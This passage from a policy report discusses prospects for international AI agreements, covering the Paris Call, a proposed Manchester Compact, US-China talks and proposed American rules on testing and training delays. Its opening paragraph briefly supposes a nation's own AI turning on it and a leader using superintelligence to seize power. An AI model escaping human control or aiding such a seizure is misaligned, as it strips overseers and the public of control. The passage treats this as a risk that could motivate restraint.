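An AI agreement is easier than a nuclear one in one respect, because governments may fear their own AI. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a country's own AI is far more likely to turn on it than its nuclear weapons are to explode by accident, and that a president could use superintelligence to take power at home. A leading state that believed this would have reasons for restraint that nuclear powers lacked. In Roussel and colleagues' model, even the state that is behind pauses if it fears losing control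 enough. But the argument applies only to governments that accept the danger, and Friedman objects that China's leaders might understand it and still prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control.

### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

Governments have signed nothing close to these designs. So far they have mostly chosen broad participation or voluntary promises. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026 as the first international AI forum in which all 193 member states took part. They will meet again in New York in May 2027.

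The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, has a narrower membership. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings of serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta have little reason to join because the Call has no penalty for staying out. It does include some companies whose government has not signed.

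Britain wants a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek it, as the Prime Minister's Office reports in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, which gives the compact a better starting point than the Paris Call, but Britain may have to accept terms that change little to get both to sign. A compact on disclosure could still help a later agreement, since governments that report incidents in a common form would find it easier to agree on what to inspect.

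The United States and China have made less progress with each other. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends a modest approach called "AI safety in parallel". Before talks planned for September, the Center for American Progress urged the two governments to discuss the pace of AI development, and said that an agreement would need mutual self-interest more than trust. The two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen in November but reached no new agreement on advanced technology.

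Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to adopt matching rules. Dario Amodei's proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) would be a start on the American rules. They include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training, though Amodei opposes a general pause. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

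A national law can't make foreign rivals wait. If the American lead over China is about six months, one such delay would use up between a third and a half of it, and two or three could use up all of it. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers slowed down too, and Kokotajlo expects they would, because much of their progress builds on American work.
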